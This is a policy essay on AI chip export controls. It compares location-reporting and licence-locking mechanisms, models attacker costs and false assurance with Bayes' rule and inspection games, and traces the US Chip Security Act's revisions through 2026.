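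An attacker who expects no penalty has no reason to tamper with a report. A shell company that will soon disappear or a government that doesn't care who knows can just unplug the chips. A lock still affects these attackers, because it stops the chip whether or not anyone can punish the owner. A determined state is therefore more likely to attack a lock than a report.

For a lock, the owner compares the cost of the attack with the value that the chip regains. If it costs $K$ to develop a method and $m$ to apply it to each chip, an attack on $N$ chips pays when

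$$\frac{K}{N} + m < V ,$$

where $V$ is the regained value per chip. Suppose the method costs $10 million to develop and almost nothing to apply, and unlocking a useless chip makes it worth about $30,000. Over 10,000 chips, the attack costs $1,000 each, and the owner comes out $290 million ahead. An owner with only 334 chips would still recover the cost. If the lock merely halves the chip's value, the owner needs 667 chips. A developer who sells the method to other people can spread the cost further, as happened with Nvidia's mining limiter.

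An attack that requires $40,000 of laboratory work on each chip loses money however many chips the owner has, although a state might pay that much for chips it can't get any other way. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) therefore prioritizes stopping attacks that work cheaply on thousands of chips.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that the equipment for examining and altering circuits is getting cheaper. They also cite 2023 reports of assembly lines converting gaming cards for AI data centres. Rearranging the parts of a card is much easier than altering a circuit, but the reports suggest that workshops will modify hardware in bulk when it is profitable.

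Chipmakers can also raise the attacker's costs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that owners replace AI chips every two or three years, so if makers fix the known flaws in each generation, attackers have to start again. Makers could also vary the design of the lock. If the 10,000 chips had ten designs, each needing its own $10 million attack, the cost would rise to $10,000 a chip and the attack would still be profitable. With 50 designs, the cost would be $50,000 a chip, more than the chip is worth.

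### What lawful owners want

A lawful owner has little reason to forge a report, because an accurate one would already show that the chips are where they should be. Forging one would cost money and risk a penalty without improving the result.

The same owner may still want a lock removed, because a late licence renewal can stop lawful work and the issuer might later refuse licences for political reasons. Suppose a $30,000 chip lasts three years, losing about $27 of value a day. If the owner expects the lock to waste 20 of those days, removing it saves about $550 a chip. A 5% chance that the issuer cuts the owner off halfway through the chip's life adds $750 to the expected saving.

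The $1,300 total is far less than the smuggler's $30,000, but more than the $1,000 the attack costs per chip. A company with a reputation to protect would probably still obey the law, but it would have a reason to lobby against the lock or buy chips from a maker that doesn't use one.

The contrast between reports and locks is weaker when an accurate report would reveal something the owner has a lawful reason to hide. O'Gara and colleagues note that reports could expose trade secrets, that data given to a regulator might leak, and that information about military computing is especially sensitive. A defence ministry, for example, might legally run a secret cluster and still want to report a false location. Such an owner will forge a report if the expected harm from disclosure exceeds the cost of tampering plus the expected penalty. O'Gara and colleagues add that even the fear of leaks could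 make developers race harder to stay ahead of rivals who might learn their methods.

Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally in tension. A report that confirms only the country a chip is in, or only that a training run stayed under a limit, gives lawful owners the least reason to falsify it, but it also gives an inspector less detail to check against other records.

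### What a clean report is worth

*False assurance* is more confidence in compliance than a mechanism's output justifies. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes the two errors an inspector can make: false alarms, which accuse someone who complied, and non-detections, which clear someone who didn't.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a clean report should reassure a regulator. Let $v$ be the share of operators who are violators, $\beta$ the chance that a violator passes the check, and $\alpha$ the chance that a lawful operator sets off a false alarm. Then

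$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{v\beta}{v\beta + (1-v)(1-\alpha)} .$$

Suppose that 5% of operators are violators and that 2% of lawful operators set off false alarms. For 1,000 operators, the results are:

| | Violators pass 20% of the time | Violators pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Violators with clean reports | 10 | 40 |
| Lawful operators with clean reports | 931 | 931 |
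| Chance that an operator with a clean report is a violator | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Violators who set off an alarm | 40 | 10 |
| Lawful operators who set off an alarm | 19 | 19 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 68% | 34% |

A clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 5% to about 1% with the better check, but only to about 4% with the worse one. The regulator therefore learns little from a clean report when the worse check is used.

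A regulator who publishes the share of clean reports will announce higher compliance when the check is worse, because the worse check clears 971 operators and the better one clears 941. The regulator can estimate the false-alarm rate by testing operators known to comply. Finding out how many violators pass is much harder, because they have no reason to come forward. One way is to pay a team to try to cheat. Petrie recommends having researchers with no ties to the chipmaker run such tests on firmware licences.

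### How violators get clean reports

If violators can forge reports, the better of two checks can become the worse one. Suppose three-quarters of violators can always forge a clean report and the rest still pass 20% of the time. Then 80% of all violators pass. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) describes research showing that physical access can undermine attestation on current hardware, and Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protections. Regulators should therefore be cautious about assuming a low pass rate for violators who keep the chips in their own buildings.

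An attacker can also interfere with the landmarks, the servers that check a chip's location, without touching the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone who alters a landmark's clock or calibration could make it misjudge distances. A faulty landmark could affect the results for every chip it checks, whereas a stolen key affects the reports of one chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite a location protocol that still works if attackers control a limited share of the landmarks.

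Chips that were never enrolled don't appear in the reports. An operator can use them to break the rules and still pass as often as a lawful operator would, with every report genuine. O'Gara and colleagues note that makers are producing growing numbers of chips without governance mechanisms, so each year of delay increases the number of chips the reports miss.

Even good reports achieve little if the agency receiving them doesn't follow up. Suppose violators pass the check only 20% of the time, but an understaffed agency investigates one alarm in four. Only 20% of violators then face an inquiry. If officials assume that an operator they have never questioned is complying, they will be wrong about 4% of the time, the same as if 80% of violators had passed the check. This is a realistic worry for US export controls, since CSIS finds that BIS lacks the staff and tools to monitor chips across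 global supply chains.

A true report can also mislead if it is about the wrong thing. For example, a chip in Johor can pass every location check while a company in China uses it over the internet. If the rule is about who uses the chip, violators and lawful operators both pass a location check 98% of the time, so the chance of a violation stays at 5% after any number of clean reports. More precise location checks would not change this.

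### Locks that fail together

A broken lock gives false assurance when a regulator assumes that it still works. The danger is greatest when all the locks share a flaw. Suppose each of 100,000 locks has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 1,000 chips will be unlocked, probably scattered among many owners. If they can only fail together, there is a 99% chance that no chips will be unlocked and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is 1,000 chips in both cases, but a shared flaw could unlock whole data centres at once.

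Firmware locks are especially vulnerable to tampering because owners can keep a flawed version by refusing later updates. If a lock sends no reports, the regulator may not find out that someone has removed it. Suppose the regulator stops issuing licences for 10,000 diverted chips and hears nothing more. The chips might be idle, or the owner might have unlocked them so that they run without licences. Hearing nothing is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it should not make the regulator more confident that the chips are idle.

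The prices of smuggled chips might help show whether anyone can remove the lock. If buyers pay nearly as much for locked chips as for unlocked ones, someone has probably found a way to do it.

Ansari warns that policies that ignore attackers can create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. That risk is probably greater for mechanisms that enforce restrictions than for those that produce evidence. A government that thinks its chips cannot run without permission may see little point in paying for inspections.

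### False alarms and false lockouts

Lawful owners bear most of the cost when a mechanism wrongly finds a violation. A false alarm from a reporting mechanism leads to an inquiry, which might take $10,000 of staff time. A false lockout by an enforcement mechanism stops the cluster. At about $27 per chip per day, idling 10,000 chips for three days wastes about $820,000, not counting missed deadlines or lost customers.

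Suppose that acting on an alarm prevents harm $L$ if the operator is a violator and costs $C$ if the operator is innocent. If $P$ is the chance that the alarm is correct, acting is worthwhile when

$$P > \frac{C}{C+L} .$$

For a violation that would do $1 million of harm, an inquiry is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being correct, while a three-day lockout needs at least a 45% chance. An alarm from the better check in the table is correct 68% of the time, which would justify either response, but an alarm from the worse check is correct only 34% of the time, which would justify only an inquiry. If the violation could do $1 billion of harm, the threshold for a lockout would fall below 0.1%, so an alarm from either check would justify one.

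Small error rates add up in a large cluster, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Suppose each chip wrongly locks itself once every 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. A cluster of 10,000 chips then has one false lockout a day on average. A training run that needs every chip would stop on about 63% of days, since

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63 .$$

Operators already keep spare chips and save their progress in case of ordinary faults, so they could probably cope with occasional lockouts of individual chips. Spares wouldn't help if an error at the licensing office locked every chip at once. A reporting mechanism with the same error rate would produce about one false alarm a day, and the verifier could settle many of those by sending a second challenge.

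Inquiries can cause other problems. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that in medical research, the accepted rate of false alarms is set by convention. In nuclear safeguards, a false alarm can have serious consequences for both the inspector and the inspected state, so they think the rate needs to be set with those consequences in mind. The same would apply to an AI treaty, where a wrong accusation could give a government an excuse to leave.

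A regulator can always miss fewer violators by accepting more false alarms. For location checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a restricted place unless it replies fast enough to rule that out. IAPS expected that the strictest version of the timing test might fail more than half of the chips that are where they should be. Suppose such a rule flags 50% of lawful operators and lets only 2% of violators pass. If 50 of 1,000 operators are violators, a clean report leaves a 0.2% chance of a violation. However, only 49 of the 524 alarms are correct. This might be acceptable if each alarm leads to a phone call, but if each alarm triggered a region lock, the rule would shut down half of the lawful operators.

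### Cross-checks

The first remedy is to compare a report with other evidence. If violators pass each of two independent checks 20% of the time, only 4% pass both. Two clean results then lower the chance of a violation from 5% to about 0.2%. However, almost 4% of lawful operators fail at least one of the two checks, up from 2% with one check.

The calculation works only if the checks are independent. Two reports signed with the same key are not independent, because anyone who steals the key can forge both. If every violator who passes the first check also passes the second, the second check adds no evidence and the chance of a violation stays at about 1%.

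Useful cross-checks therefore come from outside the chip. For location, O'Gara and colleagues suggest examining the signals' route through the network. Internet providers could describe their network layouts, and chip users could report which provider they use. None of this evidence is enough alone, but a forger would have to make all of it agree with the signals' timing. Ansari suggests checking chip registries for inconsistencies, such as two sites claiming the same chip.

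Checks inside the chip can still make tampering harder. Petrie proposes that a licensed chip compare several meters and discard the rest of its licence if their readings differ. An attacker then has to alter all the meters consistently. But if one meter develops an ordinary fault, a lawful owner loses computing time.

### Spot inspections

An inspector who visits the site can find unenrolled chips and signs of tampering that no remote check would reveal. Visits are expensive, so regulators need to know the minimum number they need. The sampling formula for training records gives the number of chips to examine. Inspection games also cover the timing of visits and the size of the penalty.

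One of Avenhaus and Krieger's models fits a year divided into quarters. An inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, and the inspector can also make one surprise visit after the first, second or third quarter. The operator gains $d$ for each quarter that a violation goes undetected and loses $b$ when the inspector finds it. Both sides choose their plans in advance. If the surprise visit never misses a violation, the operator complies when

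$$\frac{b}{d} > \frac{11}{6} \approx 1.8 .$$

The penalty needed to deter violations rises to about 2.1 quarters' gain if a visit misses 20% of them, and to 3.4 if it misses 80%. For an operator who gains $5 million a quarter, that is the difference between a little over $10 million and $17 million. Effective tampering therefore weakens the deterrent effect of an existing fine, even if the number of visits stays the same.

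Operators may also count the visits and wait until the inspector has used them up, a case that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves exactly. The inspector has $m$ visits to spread over $n$ periods, and the penalty is $b$ times the gain from a successful violation. If the operator plans a single violation and both sides play as well as they can, the violation is worth this share of its full gain:

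$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\, b^{\,m-i}} .$$

With three visits in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain, the operator can still expect about 55% of the gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the operator can expect only about 5%. With the heavier penalty, the inspector should also visit less often at first, to keep more visits for later in the year. The chance of a visit in the first month should be about 9%, compared with 22% under the lighter penalty.

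Von Stengel also finds that an inspector who commits to the random schedule beforehand can get the operator to comply as long as visits remain. After the last visit, the operator no longer risks being caught. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the number of remaining visits secret.

The model assumes that a visit reveals only a violation under way at the time. Chips that keep training records are easier to police, because an inspector can find evidence of a run that ended months earlier. A lack of reports from locked chips doesn't show whether the locks still work, but an inspector can test this by withholding licences from a few chips and seeing whether they stop.

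### Making owners explain silence

A missing report is weak evidence of a violation if lawful operators' chips also often fail to report, because the chips are idle or the data centre has no outside connection. Suppose 5% of operators are violators, and that 60% of violators and 30% of lawful operators have chips that fail to report. A missing report then raises the chance that an operator is a violator from 5% to only about 10%.

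The evidence becomes much stronger if owners have to explain every gap. They might declare idle chips in advance and have each chip answer a challenge when it is switched on again. Suppose this leaves only 1% of lawful operators with an unexplained gap. Even if half of the silent violators invent an acceptable excuse, an operator with an unexplained gap now has about a 61% chance of being a violator.

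Violators with plausible explanations are harder to find. Under the same assumptions, an operator whose explanation the regulator accepted still has about a 5% chance of being a violator, so the explanation is not evidence of compliance. Inspectors should therefore visit some of these operators too and ask to see the idle chips.

The same rule can make a silent lock more informative, because an owner who stops applying for licences would have to show that the chips are switched off, sold or destroyed. An owner could get around this by removing the locks and continuing to apply. The proof of use that Petrie wants before each renewal would expose an owner who collects licences without using them, unless the attack that removed the locks also lets the owner forge that proof.

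## The Chip Security Act and the case for monitoring first

A regulator can make owners explain missing reports only if a law requires the reports. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress seemed close to passing in December 2026, would create such a requirement for AI chips sold abroad. The Commerce Department would first require a way to check whether chips had reached China or another forbidden destination, and would then study whether to require anything stronger. Revisions to the bill between May 2025 and June 2026 gave Commerce more time, let companies use physical inspections instead of signals from the chip, and removed a study of ways to alter how smuggled chips work.

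### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, sponsored an almost identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the Democrat Bill Foster as a co-sponsor.

Cotton's bill had two stages. In the first, Commerce would have had 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The bill did not define location verification. But it limited this stage to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law, so Commerce could not have required a technology that nobody had built yet.

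The first stage would also have required export licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.

In the second stage, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had a year to study further mechanisms. The study would have had to cover "workload verification" (checking what a chip computes) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If Commerce found any of the mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years. A restriction could therefore have followed the location checks within about three years, without another vote in Congress.

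### Three rounds of changes

Huizenga's side revised the bill twice that summer. A 15 July draft marked up the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and a cleaner version followed in late August as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The August draft was still unfinished. For example, it gave Commerce two years to complete the second-stage study but only one year to report the results.

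In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the next year's defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers in listed export-control categories | Similar categories, which Commerce may narrow to products marketed for AI data centres | Data-centre products only, with ordinary processors and network switches exempt |
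| What a company must be able to check | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, company certifications, timed replies, or others that Commerce approves | The same, but more kinds of company may certify |
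| Deadline for the first stage | 180 days | One year | One year, following a study |
| Reporting suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require it |
| Second-stage study | Due in one year; includes workload checks and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Due in two years; leaves out both topics | Due in two years, then yearly for three years; leaves out both topics |
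| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require the improvements it identifies | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |
| Kill switches | No clause | The bill does not require them | The bill does not require them |

For the first stage, the 2025 drafts allowed methods that don't involve the chip, as well as timed replies to a trusted landmark server. A company could satisfy the law with periodic audits at the approved data centre. An American company or its subsidiary could instead certify that it had accounted for all its chips, provided it kept continuous and secure control of them. The law might therefore leave many chips without a built-in reporting mechanism.

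The June 2026 version also changed the first stage so that a company no longer needs to know where a chip is, as long as it can tell whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. Timed replies suit this requirement because a quick reply can rule out China without revealing which building the chip is in. But a chip that moved without permission from Malaysia to a country not on the list could still pass, even if a smuggler planned to send it on to China later.

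The 2026 version made the duty to report potentially broader but no longer mandatory. The 2025 versions required licence holders to report credible information about a diversion, so a company that never looked would have had little to report. Under the 2026 version, Commerce can require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That would cover chips that stop responding without explanation. But Commerce can also leave the duty out, and an exporter whose customer's chips stopped responding would then have no new obligation to tell anyone.

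The bill's treatment of chip users also changed. The 2025 reporting duty covered chips that had gone to a different user. The 2026 version requires Commerce's initial study to consider both illegally "accessed" and diverted chips, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would not violate that requirement. Congress put its remote access provisions in a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

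The exemptions also leave some gaps. The 2026 version exempts gaming cards unless their makers design or market them for data centres, although workshops have converted gaming cards for AI work. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States either. A smuggler who bought chips from an American reseller and shipped them abroad without a licence would be committing a crime, but nobody would have had to put a location check on the chips beforehand.

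### What would have happened to the 2,400 chips

The Malaysian smuggling case shows why it matters which method Commerce accepts. If Commerce had accepted one audit a year, the shell company could have had almost twelve months after an inspection to ship the chips to China, and it might no longer have existed by the next one.

With daily timed replies, the chips would have stopped replying, or started replying too slowly, soon after they left the building. If the rule allowed a week for repairs, BIS could have heard about the chips within about eight days. That would probably have been too late to recover them, but early enough to stop the same people from receiving a second order.

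A certification is more credible from a large American cloud company that runs its own buildings and has a lot to lose by lying. The 2026 version of the bill lets Commerce vary the required mechanism by region and by company, so it could accept certifications from such a company and require timed replies from a new reseller. This seems the most sensible way to use the bill's flexibility, but the bill doesn't require it. A rule that let every exporter choose the cheapest method would have caught the Malaysian buyer late or not at all.

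### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Huizenga's office reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. Committees sometimes hold a voice vote and then a recorded one, which may explain the difference. The day before the vote, the advocacy group FDD Action had urged members to support the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026).

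In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on competition with China, said the bill would carry out the administration's AI plan, which had called for exploring location verification.

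The Chip Security Act cleared committee 42–0 but could still wait a long time for a vote of its own, so supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. A week earlier, a motion to begin debate on the Senate's own version had failed, 50–46. As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

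By November the Senate version included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to work to keep these provisions, and Foster wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The White House had commented on the other two bills but had not endorsed any of the three.

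Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. He approved them on 3 December, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. They said that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that Congress might release the final package within days. When Eastland's report appeared on 4 December, the final text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it. The June 2026 version therefore suggests what Congress may pass, but the details could differ.

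The NDAA has passed every year for half a century, so the bill's chances looked good. But negotiators can still remove provisions late in the process. In 2025, a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's NDAA. That act would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips.

### The industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this warning in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column opposing all three chip bills.

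Nvidia's own decisions have weakened the claim that tracking may be infeasible. As Eastland points out, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group made that claim before Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign customers. The bill also accepts on-site audits, which are established and feasible. It is fairer to criticize tracking as untested, because Nvidia's software has run mostly on the machines of customers who wanted it. Its record is therefore little evidence of how well it would withstand a smuggler, and even weaker evidence about chips from other makers.

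The former congressman's main argument is about lost sales. He voted for the 1998 defence bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He expects chip buyers to avoid American products in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

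The satellite case is a warning, because a foreign chipmaker could easily advertise its products as free of American trackers. The Huawei figures are much weaker evidence, because Huawei made those sales before any US law required location checks, in a country where American rules already kept out Nvidia's best chips and the government wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would be a better test, and they have few comparable chips to choose from so far.

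Later versions of the bill partly address the concern about competition. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce must assess foreign chips every year and can waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Before granting a waiver, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Industry could therefore get relief later, but it would have to produce evidence of the harm it now only predicts.

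### Foster's plan to do both at once

Foster's original 2025 plan combined the two classes: it would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill he then co-sponsored kept the tracking and left any restriction to the second stage. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce may decide not to require anything from that stage. Foster still intends to propose a licence requirement in 2027.

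Under the Chip Security Act, a chip diverted to China keeps running while BIS investigates the buyer. Under Foster's 2025 plan, the chip would fail to start the next time someone switched it on, provided the smuggler had not removed the block and the block detected that the chip had no valid licence.

Each of those conditions would have been hard to meet in 2025. A block on starting up needs a system for issuing licences to every lawful owner before it takes effect on any chip. Unless chipmakers waited for new hardware, the block would also have had to rely on firmware, which gives the weakest protection against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. Foster's plan would have done more against smuggled chips than the Chip Security Act, but a mistake in it would have stopped honest customers' machines. His decision to move in two steps is reasonable even if the final aim is to require licences.

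### Why start with monitoring

People support this order for different reasons, the most practical of which is readiness. In Ansari's ratings, every near-term mechanism on the chip is a reporting one, and the bill has much the same effect because it is limited to techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. RAND held a workshop with 13 experts in April 2024 and published the results in June 2025. Some participants thought narrow mechanisms were more feasible. This modestly supports a location check, which does one simple job, but a simple lock could be narrow too, and the views of some members of such a small group can't settle the question.

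Monitoring is also cheap for the government. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the version the committee approved would require the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each per year. That comes to $12 million between 2026 and 2031. By the later IAPS estimate, the landmark servers would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, whoever paid for them.

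CBO finds that the bill's private-sector mandates would cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which a federal law on mandates applies. That law doesn't count conditions on an export licence as mandates, because nobody has a right to a licence. The finding therefore covers only requests for information from companies that need no licence. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on location checks, audits or certifications, so it doesn't show that the bill would be cheap for chip companies.

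A third argument is that a false alarm does less harm than a false lockout. The 2026 version gives a company time to repair a faulty mechanism before it has to report anything. If the mechanism could block the chip from starting up, the chip might be unusable during that time.

The bill's sponsors hope that buyers will accept monitoring because it could get them more chips. Their 2025 texts include a declaration that better detection of smuggling may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The June 2026 version drops the declaration but requires Commerce to recommend any changes that would let chips with security mechanisms go to more places. A recommendation is weaker than the advance promise that CNAS proposed. A data-centre owner in Malaysia would bear the cost of monitoring from the first year, with no guarantee that Commerce's recommendations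 would lead to easier terms.

Monitoring can also supply data for designing a later restriction. In an invented example, 200,000 lawful chips answer challenges for a year. In a typical month, 1% of them go silent for more than three days, but only 0.1% for more than 30 days. A lock that allowed three days of silence would have stopped 2,000 lawful chips a month, and one that allowed 30 days would have stopped 200. Through monitoring, the regulator could learn this without stopping any chips, then decide whether sparing the other 1,800 was worth giving every smuggler an extra 27 days of use.

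If large cloud companies choose certifications and others choose audits, their chips will produce no record of missed replies, and a lock designed using records from the remaining chips might suit only smaller operators. The records also can't show how well a lock would resist attack, because people have much more to gain from removing a lock than from faking a report. The second-stage study is supposed to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. To do that well, Commerce would have to pay people to attack prototypes.

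### What monitoring first leaves undone

A record is useful only if somebody has time to act on it. Suppose the bill covers 500,000 chips and 1% of them fail a check in a given month. Ten officials would share 5,000 alerts, or about 24 each per working day. If the 5,000 chips were in 100 data centres, the work would be manageable, since each official would have ten sites to ask about. But CBO expects the same ten people to also finalise the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

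CBO also expects that "very few additional people and entities" would face penalties under the bill. It made this forecast to estimate government revenue, not to judge how well location checks work, but the forecast is consistent with the concern that BIS would collect more evidence of smuggling than it could turn into cases. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for investigators as well as rule-writers. CBO's estimate of the bill's total cost is small enough that doubling the spending would hardly affect the budget.

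The bill also does little about chips that smugglers have already moved. Its requirements apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so an older chip would need a mechanism if its owner legally resold it within Malaysia after the rule took effect. A smuggled chip in Shanghai will never go through such a sale. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled AI chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the final rule came a year after the law and smuggling continued at that rate, a similar number could reach China in the meantime. One of the cases that supporters cite gives a sense of the money involved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, prosecutors accused three people in March 2026 of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. (At about $283,000 each, these were presumably whole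 servers.)

A later restriction would not cover those chips either, unless their owners installed it. This is a reason to start soon with whatever works, which favours monitoring because Commerce could require it within a year. It is also a reason to begin developing locks early, since more chips will be sold without them in the meantime.

The lead times make this more pressing. By the 2024 estimates, secure hardware needs 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to spread. Suppose the Chip Security Act became law on 31 December 2026. Under the deadlines in the June 2026 version, the main dates would be:

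- 29 July 2027: Commerce reports on which mechanisms it plans to require.
- 27 September 2027: Commerce publishes draft regulations.
- 31 December 2027: the final rule is due.
- 31 December 2028: the first study of stronger mechanisms is due.
- 31 December 2030: Commerce's power to require the mechanisms from that study runs out, if the study finished on time.

Hardware locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if chipmakers began development when the law passed, but two years later, between mid-2034 and the end of 2036, if they waited for the 2028 study before starting any development. Commerce's power to act on the first study would also last only two years, while development could take four, so Commerce might have to rely on one of the three later annual studies.

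Congress doesn't have to put restrictions first. The bill already requires Commerce to identify research that would make the mechanisms more robust and to create incentives for it. Congress could fund work on tamper-resistant hardware and licence systems while location checks are the only requirement. The main harm from monitoring first would come from using it as a reason to postpone this research. A record of a forbidden training run that takes a week may arrive too late whatever the budget, and the bill doesn't try to address that problem.

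### Whether one leads to the other

The Chip Security Act would make it easier to introduce operating licences later, even if nobody intended that. It would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. A licensing office would need the same list. If many owners also installed reporting software and got used to updating it, a regulator could ask them to install a lock through another update.

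Foster and other supporters of licences welcome this. A buyer abroad might see the same record as preparation for a switch under American control, as the dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy based much of its warning about kill switches on the part of Cotton's bill that required a study of modifying illicitly acquired chips. Huizenga's drafts have omitted that study since July 2025, so the objection no longer applies to them in its original form. They still require Commerce to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include a lock.

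Supporters and opponents have both overstated what the bill does about kill switches. The clause in the June 2026 version provides only that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill may still allow Commerce to require one, although the CAIS Action Fund maintains that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The same list of clauses also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, so the department might be able to make a lock a condition of an export licence without using this bill.

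A real ban would have to state that Commerce *may not* require such a mechanism. That would reassure buyers more than the current clause does, though a later Congress could repeal it. Foster would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban before his licences could take effect. Only the final wording will show whether the negotiators made that change.
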